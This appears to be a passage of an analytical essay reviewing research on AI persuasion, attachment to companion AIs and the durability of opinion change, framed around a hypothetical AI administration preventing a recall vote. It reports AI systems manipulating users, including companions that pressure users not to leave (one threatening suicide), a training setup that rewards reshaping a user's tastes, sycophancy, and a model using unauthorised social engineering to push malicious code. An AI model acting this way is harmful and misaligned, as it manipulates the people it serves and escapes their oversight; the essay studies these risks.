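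The recall's organisers could try to respond with their own AI. But Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that whoever supplies the models can decide which positions those models will argue for. If both sides had to rent their models from the administration, equal access would not make the contest fair.

### Why an earlier review found no difference

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, December 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

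That average comes from older models, often tested on a different task. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025, and the models they covered run from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of their twelve estimates compared single messages, such as a short text in favour of vaccination written by an AI or a person. In that format, human writers can take as long as they like and the AI can't respond to the reader, so it loses much of the advantage it had over the debaters.

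Format can't explain everything, because the other five estimates came from conversations. The results also varied between studies more than chance would produce. When Hölbling and colleagues considered model, format and subject together, conversation favoured AI, but an analysis with so many factors and only twelve data points can find patterns that aren't there. Newer models and better instructions probably explain some of the remaining variation. The review fairly summarises what AI could do up to early 2025, but it is a poor guide to how a current model would do in conversation with our voter.

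### From a rating to a desire

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part, usually for money. Those who talked to the debaters and canvassers earned about £12 an hour. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that the AI was more persuasive than people in nearly every group they examined, by age, politics and personality, but those groups didn't include anyone who would have closed the window after the first message. It is doubtful that people would sit through such conversations unpaid, and a voter who already distrusts the administration has a reason not to.

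The topics were also fairly easy to persuade people on. The debaters had picked policies they expected to argue well, and few people organise their lives around a policy on transport or housing. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various human persuaders. That would be a remarkable result in an election, but 52 per cent still didn't support the proposal, so the effect falls far short of what premise 2 requires.

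The donations are better evidence than the ratings, since people gave up real money, though only part of a pound they had just received. But most of those who gave presumably already cared about children. The AI told them what a few pence could do, and they acted on that existing wish, whereas the administration would need to weaken one. It also couldn't assume that a lower rating for the recall would mean fewer signatures. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite earlier work in which an AI's effect on attitudes did not predict its effect on behaviour, and conversations packed with information were worse at getting people to take political action.

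Most of the change in ratings had disappeared when the researchers followed up with participants months later. The researchers had asked about policies and a charity, not about what people wanted for their own lives. Nobody has yet had an AI try to talk people out of something they deeply want, then checked a year later whether they wanted it again.

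## Personalised influence and attachment to AI

Participants in those experiments talked to an AI system only once, usually for less than 15 minutes. An assistant that had worked with our voter for years would have two further advantages. It would know a lot about her, and she might have grown fond of it. Either can exist without the other, though people often group them together as "personalised" AI. A campaign can write a leaflet for nurses in rented flats even if none of them cares about the campaign, and viewers get attached to soap opera characters who know nothing about them.

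### What personal data add to an argument

Microtargeting is campaigners' term for tailoring a message to what they know about its recipient. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that messages ChatGPT tailored to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than generic ones did. The seven studies were small, with 1,788 participants in total.

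In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) paired 900 people with each other or with GPT-4 for live, ten-minute written debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

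GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of greater agreement by 81 per cent compared with a human opponent who had no such data. GPT-4 without the data raised them by 22 per cent, which could easily have been chance. The data didn't noticeably help human opponents.

To tell whether the data helped GPT-4, we have to compare its results with and without them. Dividing 1.81 by 1.22 gives odds about 49 per cent higher with the data, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −3 to +128 per cent. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues originally reported this difference as statistically significant because of a calculation error. They corrected the error in *Author Correction* (2026) and now accept that the comparison can't establish any extra benefit from personalisation.

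Larger experiments suggest that the benefit is small. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to try to persuade 3,681 Americans about immigration or about teachers' politics in the classroom. Some participants read a generic message, and others read one that GPT-4 had tailored to their personal details. A third group argued with GPT-4 for six turns. A fourth had a motivational interview, in which the AI asks questions that help people persuade themselves.

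In the experiments by Argyle and colleagues, the generic message, the tailored message and the argument each moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points, and the interview often did worst. The researchers had expected the interview to do best and the generic message to do worst. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of about 2 points between the methods. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues similarly estimated that tailoring added less than half a point. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes Argyle and colleagues' findings as recent, but the experiments date from May 2024.

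The debates may also have made tailoring unusually useful. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it could make few arguments, and personal data might have helped it choose them. The AI that beat the elite debaters, by contrast, made enough claims to include some that would appeal to almost anyone. The debates also required participants to argue for a randomly chosen side, which tended to harden their opinions. Only GPT-4 with personal data overcame this tendency on average, but with just 150 debates for each type of opponent, that result may be due to chance.

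In the debates and in Argyle's experiments, the personal data covered little more than a census form does. An assistant that had read a voter's messages for ten years would know whom she trusts and what worries her. Argyle and colleagues acknowledge that harder-to-get information or repeated contact might matter more. Their results show that a campaign gains little from knowing a voter's age and party, but are weak evidence about how persuasive such an assistant would be.

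### Four weeks with an AI that wants to be friends

To study attachment, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues gave people an AI for a month and varied how strongly its behaviour encouraged friendship (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025).

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers used about 16,000 pairs of friendly and reserved replies to find a steering vector, a list of numbers that makes friendly replies more likely when added to the activations. With the vector added, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B joked, confided in users, and claimed to have feelings and experiences. With the vector subtracted, it was formal and impersonal. The researchers multiplied the vector by numbers between −1 and +1 to vary the strength and direction of the effect.

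Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can weaken their effect. When the researchers simulated users asking for a different manner, models following written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

In spring 2025, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers randomised which of five versions each person used, whether the conversations were about emotional matters or British policy, and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

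The table compares the versions with positive doses to those with negative doses, in points out of 100.

| What people rated | Average lead of relationship-seeking AI | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | 7.4 | fell from 11 to 4 |
| Feeling understood by it | 10.3 | shrank slightly |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 | grew slightly |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 (no clear difference) | no clear change |

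### Wanting and liking

Psychologists distinguish between *liking*, the pleasure an experience gives, and *wanting*, the drive to have it again. They usually go together, but a smoker who no longer enjoys cigarettes may still go out in the rain to buy them.

In the trial, ratings of how engaging the relationship-seeking AI was fell by 0.17 points per session, while those of the reserved AI rose by 0.19. The gap between them therefore narrowed by 0.36 points per session, which over nineteen sessions accounts for its drop from 11 points to about 4.

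People came to want the AI more over the weeks. Kirk and colleagues measured this wanting mainly by asking people each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Sadness rose by about 2 points a week on average, and somewhat faster with the relationship-seeking AI, even as people felt less understood. By the end, people who had talked to that AI were also about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future. In the trial with a single conversation, the researchers detected no such effect a month later.

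At the end of the month, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44 per cent did. The odds of a goodbye were about twice as high as after a single conversation. However, the relationship-seeking versions did not receive significantly more goodbyes overall than the reserved ones, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest version.

The month-long trial gives good evidence that a relationship-seeking manner makes people more attached, but weaker evidence that the attachment keeps deepening. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose both the AI and a daily task that paid £12 an hour. Everyone earned the same, so lost pay can't explain the difference between versions of the AI, but the difference in how fast sadness grew was only just statistically significant.

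Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their wanting and liking had risen or fallen, and found that 23 per cent wanted the AI more while liking it less. About a quarter would have ended up in that group if everyone's ratings had drifted at random, so the comparison between versions of the AI is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking AI instead of a reserved one, about one more person showed this pattern. When the conversations were also emotional, it was one more for every 11.

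Engagement, attachment and demand for future companionship all peaked at a friendliness dose of +0.5 and were lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the unease people feel at robots that look almost human. Commercial models are approaching the most effective dose. The researchers tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model matched a dose of about +0.28.

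Whether the AI remembered people made little difference to most of these results, although they clearly noticed when it did. Their attachment depended much more on the AI's manner than on what it knew about them. A government that wanted citizens to be fond of its AI assistants would therefore not need personal data about those citizens.

### Is it addiction?

*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), a talk about research at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes people who seek more AI companionship while enjoying it less. A summary of the talk calls this pattern "addiction-like". The talk isn't independent support for Kirk's finding, since several of Kirk's co-authors work at the same institute. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a review of 12 studies of chatbots and robots concluded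 that the studies don't establish true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

Kirk and colleagues are careful about the comparison with addiction. A higher dose of a drug typically deepens dependence, whereas the friendliest AI put people off. A month with a relationship-seeking AI also didn't measurably change people's emotional health, loneliness or social ties. The researchers think the more likely harm is displacement, where people spend time with the AI instead of on something better for them.

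A smaller trial also found little overall effect. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. But with about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would often miss an effect smaller than 0.4 standard deviations. All the effects on health in Kirk's trial were far smaller than that.

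Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who most wanted company tended to see the chatbot as more human, and that people who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their relationships. An average across everyone could hide the effects on these people. But these are correlations, and people who see a chatbot as human may also be quicker to believe it has changed their lives.

Both trials recruited ordinary volunteers and paid them to talk to an AI. People who choose a companion may become much more attached. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some users grieve when an update changes their companion's personality. They feel that the company has taken away someone they knew, even though the app still works.

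Some AI companions also make it hard for users to leave. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Hiniker (2026) used diaries and interviews to follow 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. The companions coaxed users to keep talking, claimed to need their care and pushed the relationship forward without being asked. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but the behaviour resembles that of the cults Zablocki described, because it makes leaving more painful without making the relationship any more pleasant.

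### How training could produce influence nobody intended

Hiniker attributes such behaviour to companies that profit when users invest in the relationship. But an AI system could also learn to change its users without anyone intending it, if its training rewards it for their later approval. It could earn that approval by giving people what they want or by changing what they want into something easier to supply.

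Suppose our voter rates her assistant from 0 to 10 each week, and its developers train it to earn a high total over twelve weeks. She wants blunt reports on how the administration is doing. These are hard to write well, so she gives them a 6. The assistant could instead spend four weeks steering her towards light, flattering chat, which it does very well. She finds those weeks disappointing and gives each a 4, but by the fifth week she has come to enjoy the chat and gives it a 9.

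| Option | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–12 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve her present taste | 4 × 6 = 24 | 8 × 6 = 48 | 72 |
| Change her taste | 4 × 4 = 16 | 8 × 9 = 72 | 88 |

The numbers are invented, but in this example training would favour changing her taste. The assistant needs no plan or motive to do so, because training strengthens whatever behaviour has led to high ratings. The result also depends on the period over which the developers add up the ratings. Serving her existing taste earns a higher total over six weeks (36 to 34), but changing it earns a higher total over seven (43 to 42).

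Developers could try scoring both options by her original taste. If she would originally have given a week of chat only a 2, changing her taste would earn 16 + 16, or 32, far less than the other option. But that rule would also penalise an assistant that taught her to enjoy history, since she would have rated those lessons poorly at the start. Developers would need to decide which changes in a person's tastes are good, and they can't learn that from ratings.

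Rewarding only the next conversation would remove the incentive to change her taste in this example, since serving her present taste earns 6 now and changing it earns 4. But Kirk and colleagues point out that developers typically train on preferences from single interactions, when relationship-seeking AI is most appealing. In their trial, a developer who compared the versions after one session would have seen an 11-point lead for the relationship-seeking AI, but missed the later drop to 4 points and the growing demand for companionship. Training on first impressions could therefore produce attachment as a side effect.

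An AI system can also influence someone as a means to a goal that has nothing to do with that person. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) mentions one such incident from the summer of 2026. While trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge, a model used social engineering without authorisation to try to get an open-source project's maintainer to accept malicious code.

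Everyday advice contains persuasion too. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) had five models answer simulated users who asked about topics such as politics and mental health. Without being told to persuade, the models used at least one persuasive technique in all but three of their 7,657 replies, compared with 63 per cent of human replies to similar questions on Reddit. But the count includes logical argument and encouragement, which people expect from a good adviser, and the researchers didn't measure whether the replies changed anyone's mind.

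### A new desire beside the old one

The month-long trial comes closer to what the administration needs than the persuasion experiments do, because it changed something people wanted for their own lives. But people can come to want more of an AI's company without losing the desires they already had. Someone who looks forward to talking to her assistant every evening may still want the recall just as much.

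Her fondness might still make her easier to persuade. In the trial, people with a relationship-seeking AI relied on it slightly more, including by acting on its advice. They also saw it as more of a friend and less of a tool, by 14 points, and became about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems are really conscious. A voter who thinks of the administration as a conscious friend might feel that removing it would be unkind.

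However, the same steering that made the model friendlier also made it more sycophantic. On a standard test, the share of sycophantic answers rose from 37 per cent at the coldest setting tested to 89 per cent at the friendliest. If the voter told such an assistant that she supported the recall, it would probably agree with her. The administration would have to train it to disagree on this one subject, and she might then notice that it was promoting an agenda.

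Attachment could also keep her from signing without changing her mind about the recall. She might spend her evenings with the assistant and never go to a meeting, much as television seems to have kept some Americans from voting. Or she might fear that if the administration fell, she would lose her companion. She would have a strong new reason not to sign, but the organisers could answer it by promising to keep the companions running.

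## Durability: what fades and what lasts

Suppose an AI talks our voter out of signing the recall demand in March. If she has drifted back to her old opinion by November, the administration has gained eight months and will have to persuade her again. Premise 3 requires a change that lasts and also holds in people not yet born.

Retention measures durability as the share of an initial effect that is still measurable later. Because both the initial and later effects are uncertain estimates, the retention figures below are less precise than they look.

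### How long adults stay persuaded

In January 2006, Rick Perry's campaign for re-election as governor of Texas let political scientists randomize when its television advertisements started in 18 of the state's media markets. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) compared the markets using telephone polls. According to J-PAL's summary of the experiment, *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, Perry's standing rose by 4.73 points in weeks when the advertisements ran. Their effect on opinion the following week was practically zero (−0.17 points).

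Those results are weekly, so they can't show on which day the effect disappeared. *How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) used daily data on the 2000 presidential race, from interviews with about 12,000 people. It estimated that an advertisement lost half its effect in about four days, though a small part survived for at least six weeks. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, the initial effect was larger but halved in one or two days and was undetectable after about five.

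Such short-lived opinions still affect behaviour. Hill and colleagues examined actual votes in 2000 and found that advertisements shown the day before the election had about 28 times as much effect per viewing as those from the previous six weeks. They concluded that votes in the lesser races could be "rented" but not bought. An administration that knew the date of a recall vote could benefit from advertising just before it. If citizens could start a recall whenever enough of them signed a petition, the administration would have to advertise every week.

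The effects of conversations with AI last longer than those of advertisements. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recontacted some of their British participants after one month and found that 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's initial effect remained. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues went back to the people who had talked to AI, debaters, canvassers or ordinary workers. Of these, 2,782 rated the same policies again five to ten months after their conversations, with a median of ten months.

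Among the people who answered again, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points at follow-up, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. About 14 per cent of the effect therefore remained, with a range of 3 to 26 per cent based on that interval. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. They had not preregistered the follow-up, but people who had talked to an AI were about as likely to return as those who had talked to a person.

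The AI's effect did not fade faster than the humans', even though its long, instant replies leave people less time to think. The remaining 1.9 points also make it unlikely that participants had merely been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since few would keep doing so for ten months.

The result on donations is worse for the administration. About four and a half months after the appeals for Save the Children, participants received another £1 and again chose how much to give. Neither the AI's appeal nor the canvassers' had any detectable effect on that second decision, and donating resembles signing a petition much more than rating a policy does.

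Some other changes have lasted better. Nieman Lab quoted Costello, Pennycook and Rand's original finding that the reduction in conspiracy beliefs in their experiments "persisted undiminished for at least 2 months". In the record accompanying their corrected data, they describe the effect as remaining at two months. Only their first experiment followed people for that long. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, found that opinion pieces moved readers' views by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and that the effect lasted at least a month. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports effects on moral judgments after about two weeks, but it adds little evidence because only 47 people took part in the follow-up.

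### Ten minutes on a doorstep

The best-known case of durable persuasion in adults comes from deep canvassing, in which canvassers ask people about their own experience as well as making a case. In December 2014, Miami-Dade County, Florida, passed a law protecting transgender people from discrimination. Supporters feared a backlash, so they sent 56 canvassers to talk to voters for about ten minutes each. The canvassers asked voters to explain their views, showed them a video with arguments on both sides, and invited them to remember a time when others had judged them for being different.

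Researchers had recruited the voters by post for a survey that seemed unrelated, and had randomly assigned some households to a conversation about recycling instead. In total, 501 people came to the door. Those who had the conversation about prejudice became about 10 points warmer towards transgender people. By the same measure, Americans had become 8.5 points warmer towards gay men and lesbians between 1998 and 2012. The difference between the prejudice and recycling groups remained in surveys three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months later.

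The researchers also tested whether the change could survive an opposing message by showing everyone in the six-week survey an advertisement from a campaign against such a law. Support fell in both groups, but people who had talked to the canvassers stayed more supportive. By three months, the advertisement's effect had gone, while the effect of the conversation remained at 0.30 points on a scale from −3 to +3, compared with 0.36 just before the advertisement. Only 385 people answered the last survey, so the small drop may be due to chance.

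The table compares these follow-ups.

| Influence | What it changed | Time to follow-up | How much remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television advertisements in Texas | Support for the governor | 1 week | nothing measurable |
| Newspaper opinion pieces | Policy attitudes | 1 month | still measurable |
| Conversation with GPT-4o | Policy attitudes | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Conversation with GPT-4 Turbo | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | apparently most or all |
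| Deep canvassing | Warmth towards transgender people | 3 months | clearly measurable |
| Conversation with a 2025–26 AI model | Policy attitudes | about 10 months | 14% |
| Conversation with a human persuader | Policy attitudes | about 10 months | 5%, perhaps nothing |
| AI's appeal for a charity | A donation of up to £1 | about 4.5 months | nothing measurable |

These cases differ in too many ways to say that one method's effects last longer than another's. The effect in the conspiracy study might be much weaker after ten months, but nobody seems to have checked.

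### Why some changes fade more slowly

Hill and colleagues offer an explanation based on how people form opinions. Someone who pays little attention to an advertisement doesn't update her stored opinion. If a pollster calls that evening, she bases her answer on whatever she can remember, including the advertisement. A week later she has forgotten the advertisement, and her answer goes back to what it was. Someone who weighs a message as she hears it may revise her opinion and store the result. She can then keep the new opinion long after forgetting the reasons for it.

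An experiment they cite fits this account. Arguments about urban growth changed people's opinions, but most of the change had disappeared 21 days later, except in a small group who scored highest on a test of how much they enjoy thinking things through. The canvassers in Miami likewise asked voters to reason aloud and to say whether the exercise had changed their minds. But the researchers couldn't establish that this exercise made the effect last, because they hadn't compared these conversations with ones that left it out.

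What people hear afterwards may matter as much. A man who stops believing that the moon landings were fake will meet few people who try to change his mind back. People with opinions on housing or transport regularly hear the other side in the news. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that when an AI had talked people into a conspiracy theory, a correction reversed the effect. If the administration's case against the recall is one-sided, a correction could reverse its effect too, as long as people are free to offer one.

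### What monthly conversations might add

An assistant can talk to the same person many times. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate, and their follow-up makes this question pressing. A simple illustrative model shows what the answer depends on.

Suppose our voter has one conversation a month, each moves her by 12.9 points, and a constant share *r* of the accumulated effect survives from one month to the next. After the second conversation, the total is 12.9 + 12.9*r*. The third makes it 12.9 + 12.9*r* + 12.9*r*², and so on. The total approaches

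12.9 ÷ (1 − *r*)

The one-month follow-up of GPT-4o suggests that the share of the effect surviving each month, *r*, is about 0.39. The total effect of monthly conversations would then approach 12.9 ÷ 0.61, or about 21 points. The ten-month follow-up implies a higher *r*. If 1.9 of the 12.9 points survive ten months of decay at a constant rate, *r* must be about 0.826 (0.826¹⁰ ≈ 0.147), and the total approaches 74 points. Repeating the same kind of conversation every month would therefore make an enthusiastic supporter of the recall somewhat less keen under the first estimate, and an opponent under the second.

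Neither rate fits both follow-ups. If 39 per cent of the effect survived each month, 12.9 points would shrink to about a thousandth of a point in ten months, but the researchers measured 1.9. If 82.6 per cent survived each month, about twice as much would remain after the first month as Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found. The experiments used different models and issues, which may fully explain the difference. But a curve that drops steeply and then flattens would fit both results, and psychologists often find such curves when they study how people forget words and facts.

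One curve of this kind puts retention at 0.39 ÷ *t*^0.42 after *t* months. The table shows the total just after the last conversation under each assumption.

| Forgetting | 12 monthly conversations | 60 monthly conversations | Eventual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% survives each month | 21 points | 21 points | 21 points |
| 82.6% survives each month | 67 points | 74 points | 74 points |
| Steep at first, then nearly flat | 43 points | 99 points | none |

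On the last curve, the total never levels off. Each old conversation leaves an effect too small to notice, but these effects fade so slowly that they keep adding up. Hill and colleagues found that the choice of curve also mattered with real data. When they fitted different curves to the same presidential advertisements, one gave a half-life of 2 days and another gave 11. They also found modest accumulation. When a candidate held a steady advertising advantage for six weeks, what remained of the first five weeks' effect added about as much to the candidate's vote as the last week did.

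A voter who started at 62 cannot fall 99 points, so the effects of the conversations can't simply add up. Suppose instead that each conversation covers the same share of the remaining distance to zero, so she moves less as she gets closer to it. A first move of 12.9 points from 62 covers about a fifth of the distance, and the total fall then approaches 12.9 ÷ (1 − 0.79*r*). That is about 19 points with the lower *r* and 37 with the higher, which would leave her at 43 or 25. At 25 she would probably not sign, though some people who rate a recall at 25 might still join a popular one.

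Even this version may overestimate the effect, because the AI would have made its best points in the first few months, and a voter who hears the same case every month may get bored or suspicious. But it could also underestimate the effect, because going over something again usually helps people remember it. If each conversation slowed the forgetting of earlier ones, *r* would rise with practice and the effect could last much longer than any of these figures suggest. Settling this would take an experiment in which people talk to the AI repeatedly.

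### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

In the closest experiment so far, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and paid registered voters in three American states to use it for a month, so that people got used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 users to different versions for eight weeks. One version quietly argued against the user's opinion of a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation.

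After eight weeks, users of that version had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was growing. Some users of the ordinary version had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end, which moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points, and the eight weeks of quiet influence by about 1.

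This is partly because the subject hardly came up. The researchers chose it because it is related to jobs, money and AI, and after five weeks they added economic news and suggested topics to give it more chances to come up. Even so, four in ten users never saw it mentioned. Conversations about elections or voting are rarer still, at about half a per cent of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026.

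More exposure didn't increase persuasion either. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings. The top third had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further. The chatbot's remarks were brief, typically 54 words in a conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Eight weeks of brief remarks are therefore a poor test of what twelve long arguments would do, but they are evidence against the idea that small nudges inevitably add up to large changes.

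The effect may also fade quickly. It was 0.099 standard deviations among users who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one in the last seven days. This comparison is only suggestive, because users with recent openings may differ from other users in ways unrelated to timing. In a side test, the same researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that spoke well of it, and 60 per cent of the resulting effect remained three weeks later.

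Users also rated the quietly persuasive version as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. An ordinary company would lose customers this way. Our administration could make its assistant the only one available, or require citizens to attend a monthly discussion. That would provide the repetition that the experiment lacked, but everybody would know that the discussions were meant to persuade them.

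### What people learn when they are young

Pupils have to attend school for years, and a dictatorship can choose every textbook they use. They also have fewer established views to undo than adults do. The evidence on schooling under such governments points to changes that last for decades, much longer than any found in the experiments with adults.

*Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) uses national surveys from 1996 and 2006 to compare Germans born at different times. Those who grew up under the Nazis were far more hostile to Jews than people born earlier or later, even though the regime had been gone for half a century and its successors had taught the opposite. The share of committed anti-Semites, who gave extreme answers to a series of questions, was two to three times as high in this group as in the population as a whole.

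It is hard to say how much of this was due to the schools, because children also joined the Hitler Youth, heard the radio and talked to their parents. Adults who lived through the same twelve years were less affected, which suggests that age mattered. The increase was greatest in districts that had voted for anti-Semitic parties before 1914, just as Nazi broadcasts worked best where hostility to Jews had a long history. Even in this extreme case, most people who grew up under the regime did not become committed anti-Semites.

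A more recent study separates the effect of lessons from other childhood influences. Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced new politics textbooks in its senior high schools, province by province, so two students of nearly the same age could have studied different books only because of where they lived and when they started. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University and compared those who had studied the old books with those who had studied the new ones.

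Students taught from the new books thought better of China's system of government and were more sceptical of free markets. Their ideas about democracy also moved in the direction the government wanted. This is strong evidence that a curriculum can change political attitudes, because the timing of the reform had little to do with the students. However, the evidence on their behaviour was mixed. The survey took place only a few years after they left school, in a country where the same government still controlled the news, so it can't show how long the change would last without that support.

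### How fast East Germans changed back

German reunification in 1990 is a test of what happens when the support goes away. After four decades under communism, East Germans joined a country with the same language, a free press and a very different economic system. *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2007) used surveys from 1997 and 2002 that asked who should be responsible for people's financial security when they are old, ill or out of work.

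East Germans were considerably more likely than West Germans to say that the state should support people financially. They were poorer on average and had more to gain from state support, but the difference remained after researchers allowed for income. The difference shrank between two surveys, and from that rate the researchers calculated that the two populations would take one to two generations, or about 20 to 40 years, to agree.

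East Germans' attitudes outlasted their government by decades. About a third of their convergence with West Germans came from older people dying and younger ones growing up, and the rest from adults slowly changing their minds. An AI's effect on a British policy attitude faded faster, losing most of its size within ten months.

The comparison somewhat overstates communism's effect on attitudes. East Germany already had a different political and industrial history from the West, and millions of people left it before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, presumably including many who disliked the system. Some of the gap in attitudes may therefore predate the regime or reflect who stayed. The gap was also widest among older people, who had spent more years under communism. This fits an effect of long exposure better than the idea that attitudes are settled entirely in childhood.

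Early influence doesn't always last. Many children of Unification Church members, for example, left the church. But children in a dictatorship usually grow up among people who have heard the same lessons.

### An open door that few people used

An experiment in China suggests that a government might be able to preserve what its schools have taught without complete control of information. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave university students in Beijing free software for reading foreign websites that the government blocks. The experiment involved about 1,800 students and lasted eighteen months.

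Free access by itself changed very little. Only about half the students who were offered the software started using it, and hardly any of those spent time reading foreign news. Technical barriers were not their main obstacle. The students had grown up without such news and apparently saw no reason to look for it.

The researchers then spent a few months encouraging some of the students to read the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*, with quizzes that offered prizes for answers found there. These students kept reading foreign news after the prizes ended and became willing to pay for access. They knew more about events the government had censored, trusted the government less, were more pessimistic about the economy, and changed their plans.

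The experiment has two opposite implications for premise 4. A regime can keep rival messages from most people without blocking every route to those messages, because people who have never valued them don't miss them. But a few months of small prizes were enough to overcome this lack of interest and create self-sustaining demand, and an organiser who could reach citizens with something similar might undo years of schooling.

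Such an awakening might not spread very far by itself. The students told their roommates some of what they had read, but Chen and Yang found this effect too small to inform everyone else. They concluded that Chinese censorship could probably survive many people getting past it. The government would have more to fear from someone who could encourage millions of people to do so at once.

### Keeping a change in place

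Repetition is the easiest way for an AI administration to maintain a change in people's desires. Hill and colleagues argue that even short-lived effects become permanent in practice if the messages never stop. AI assistants can repeat messages indefinitely, but a change that depends on repetition begins to fade whenever the messages stop or people quit listening. The German surveys show that a change formed early in life can survive long interruptions. Producing such a change takes a generation, though, and the administration would still have to deal with the adults in the meantime.

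People can keep a belief alive without further effort from the administration, a process Schein called refreezing, but only if they repeat the belief to each other. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that people's practice social media posts changed markedly after an AI had talked them out of a conspiracy theory, but hardly changed after it had talked them into one. Friends can do little to support a belief that people keep to themselves, so the administration would need citizens who defended its rule to each other in everyday conversation.

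The supports also depend on each other. The effects of schooling are more likely to last if no rival reaches the pupils later, and neighbours are more likely to confirm a belief if they all went to the same schools. No past government kept all these supports in place permanently. Nazi schooling lasted twelve years and communist schooling in East Germany about forty, and both ended because the governments fell. A stable world administration might keep every support in place for much longer, so the historical rates of convergence might not apply to it.

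But the durable cases concern prejudice against a group, belief in a conspiracy, trust in a government, and opinions on who should pay for the unemployed. None involves people giving up the wish to govern themselves. East Germany is the most awkward case for the administration. Many of its citizens still wanted the state to look after them years after reunification, even though hundreds of thousands had marched for free elections in 1989, after four decades of being taught that the party already ruled on their behalf. However, most East Germans could watch West German television, so the party never had the monopoly on information that our administration might.

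## The wish for power and how it might be removed

Forty years of schooling under East Germany's rulers did not remove people's wish to choose who governed them. Whether an AI administration could remove that wish depends on what it consists of, and on whether anyone could tell that it had really gone.

### Power without visible conflict

In the 1950s and 1960s, American political scientists mostly studied power by looking at disputes. Robert Dahl examined decisions in the city of New Haven and asked whose preferences won. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied that a group also has power if it can keep an issue from ever coming to a decision. The sociologist Steven Lukes thought both approaches missed the most effective kind of power, which is to shape what people want so that they never come into conflict with their rulers. He calls this "the supreme exercise of power" in *Power* (Lukes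 2005), an expanded edition of a short book from 1974.

In our example, Dahl would have studied the recall vote, Bachrach and Baratz would have asked who was keeping the petition out of the shops, and Lukes would have asked why nobody had written a petition.

But contented people don't write petitions either. Lukes accepts that anyone who claims people have interests they don't recognise needs evidence that could prove the claim wrong. Such evidence can come from what people do when the pressure on them eases.

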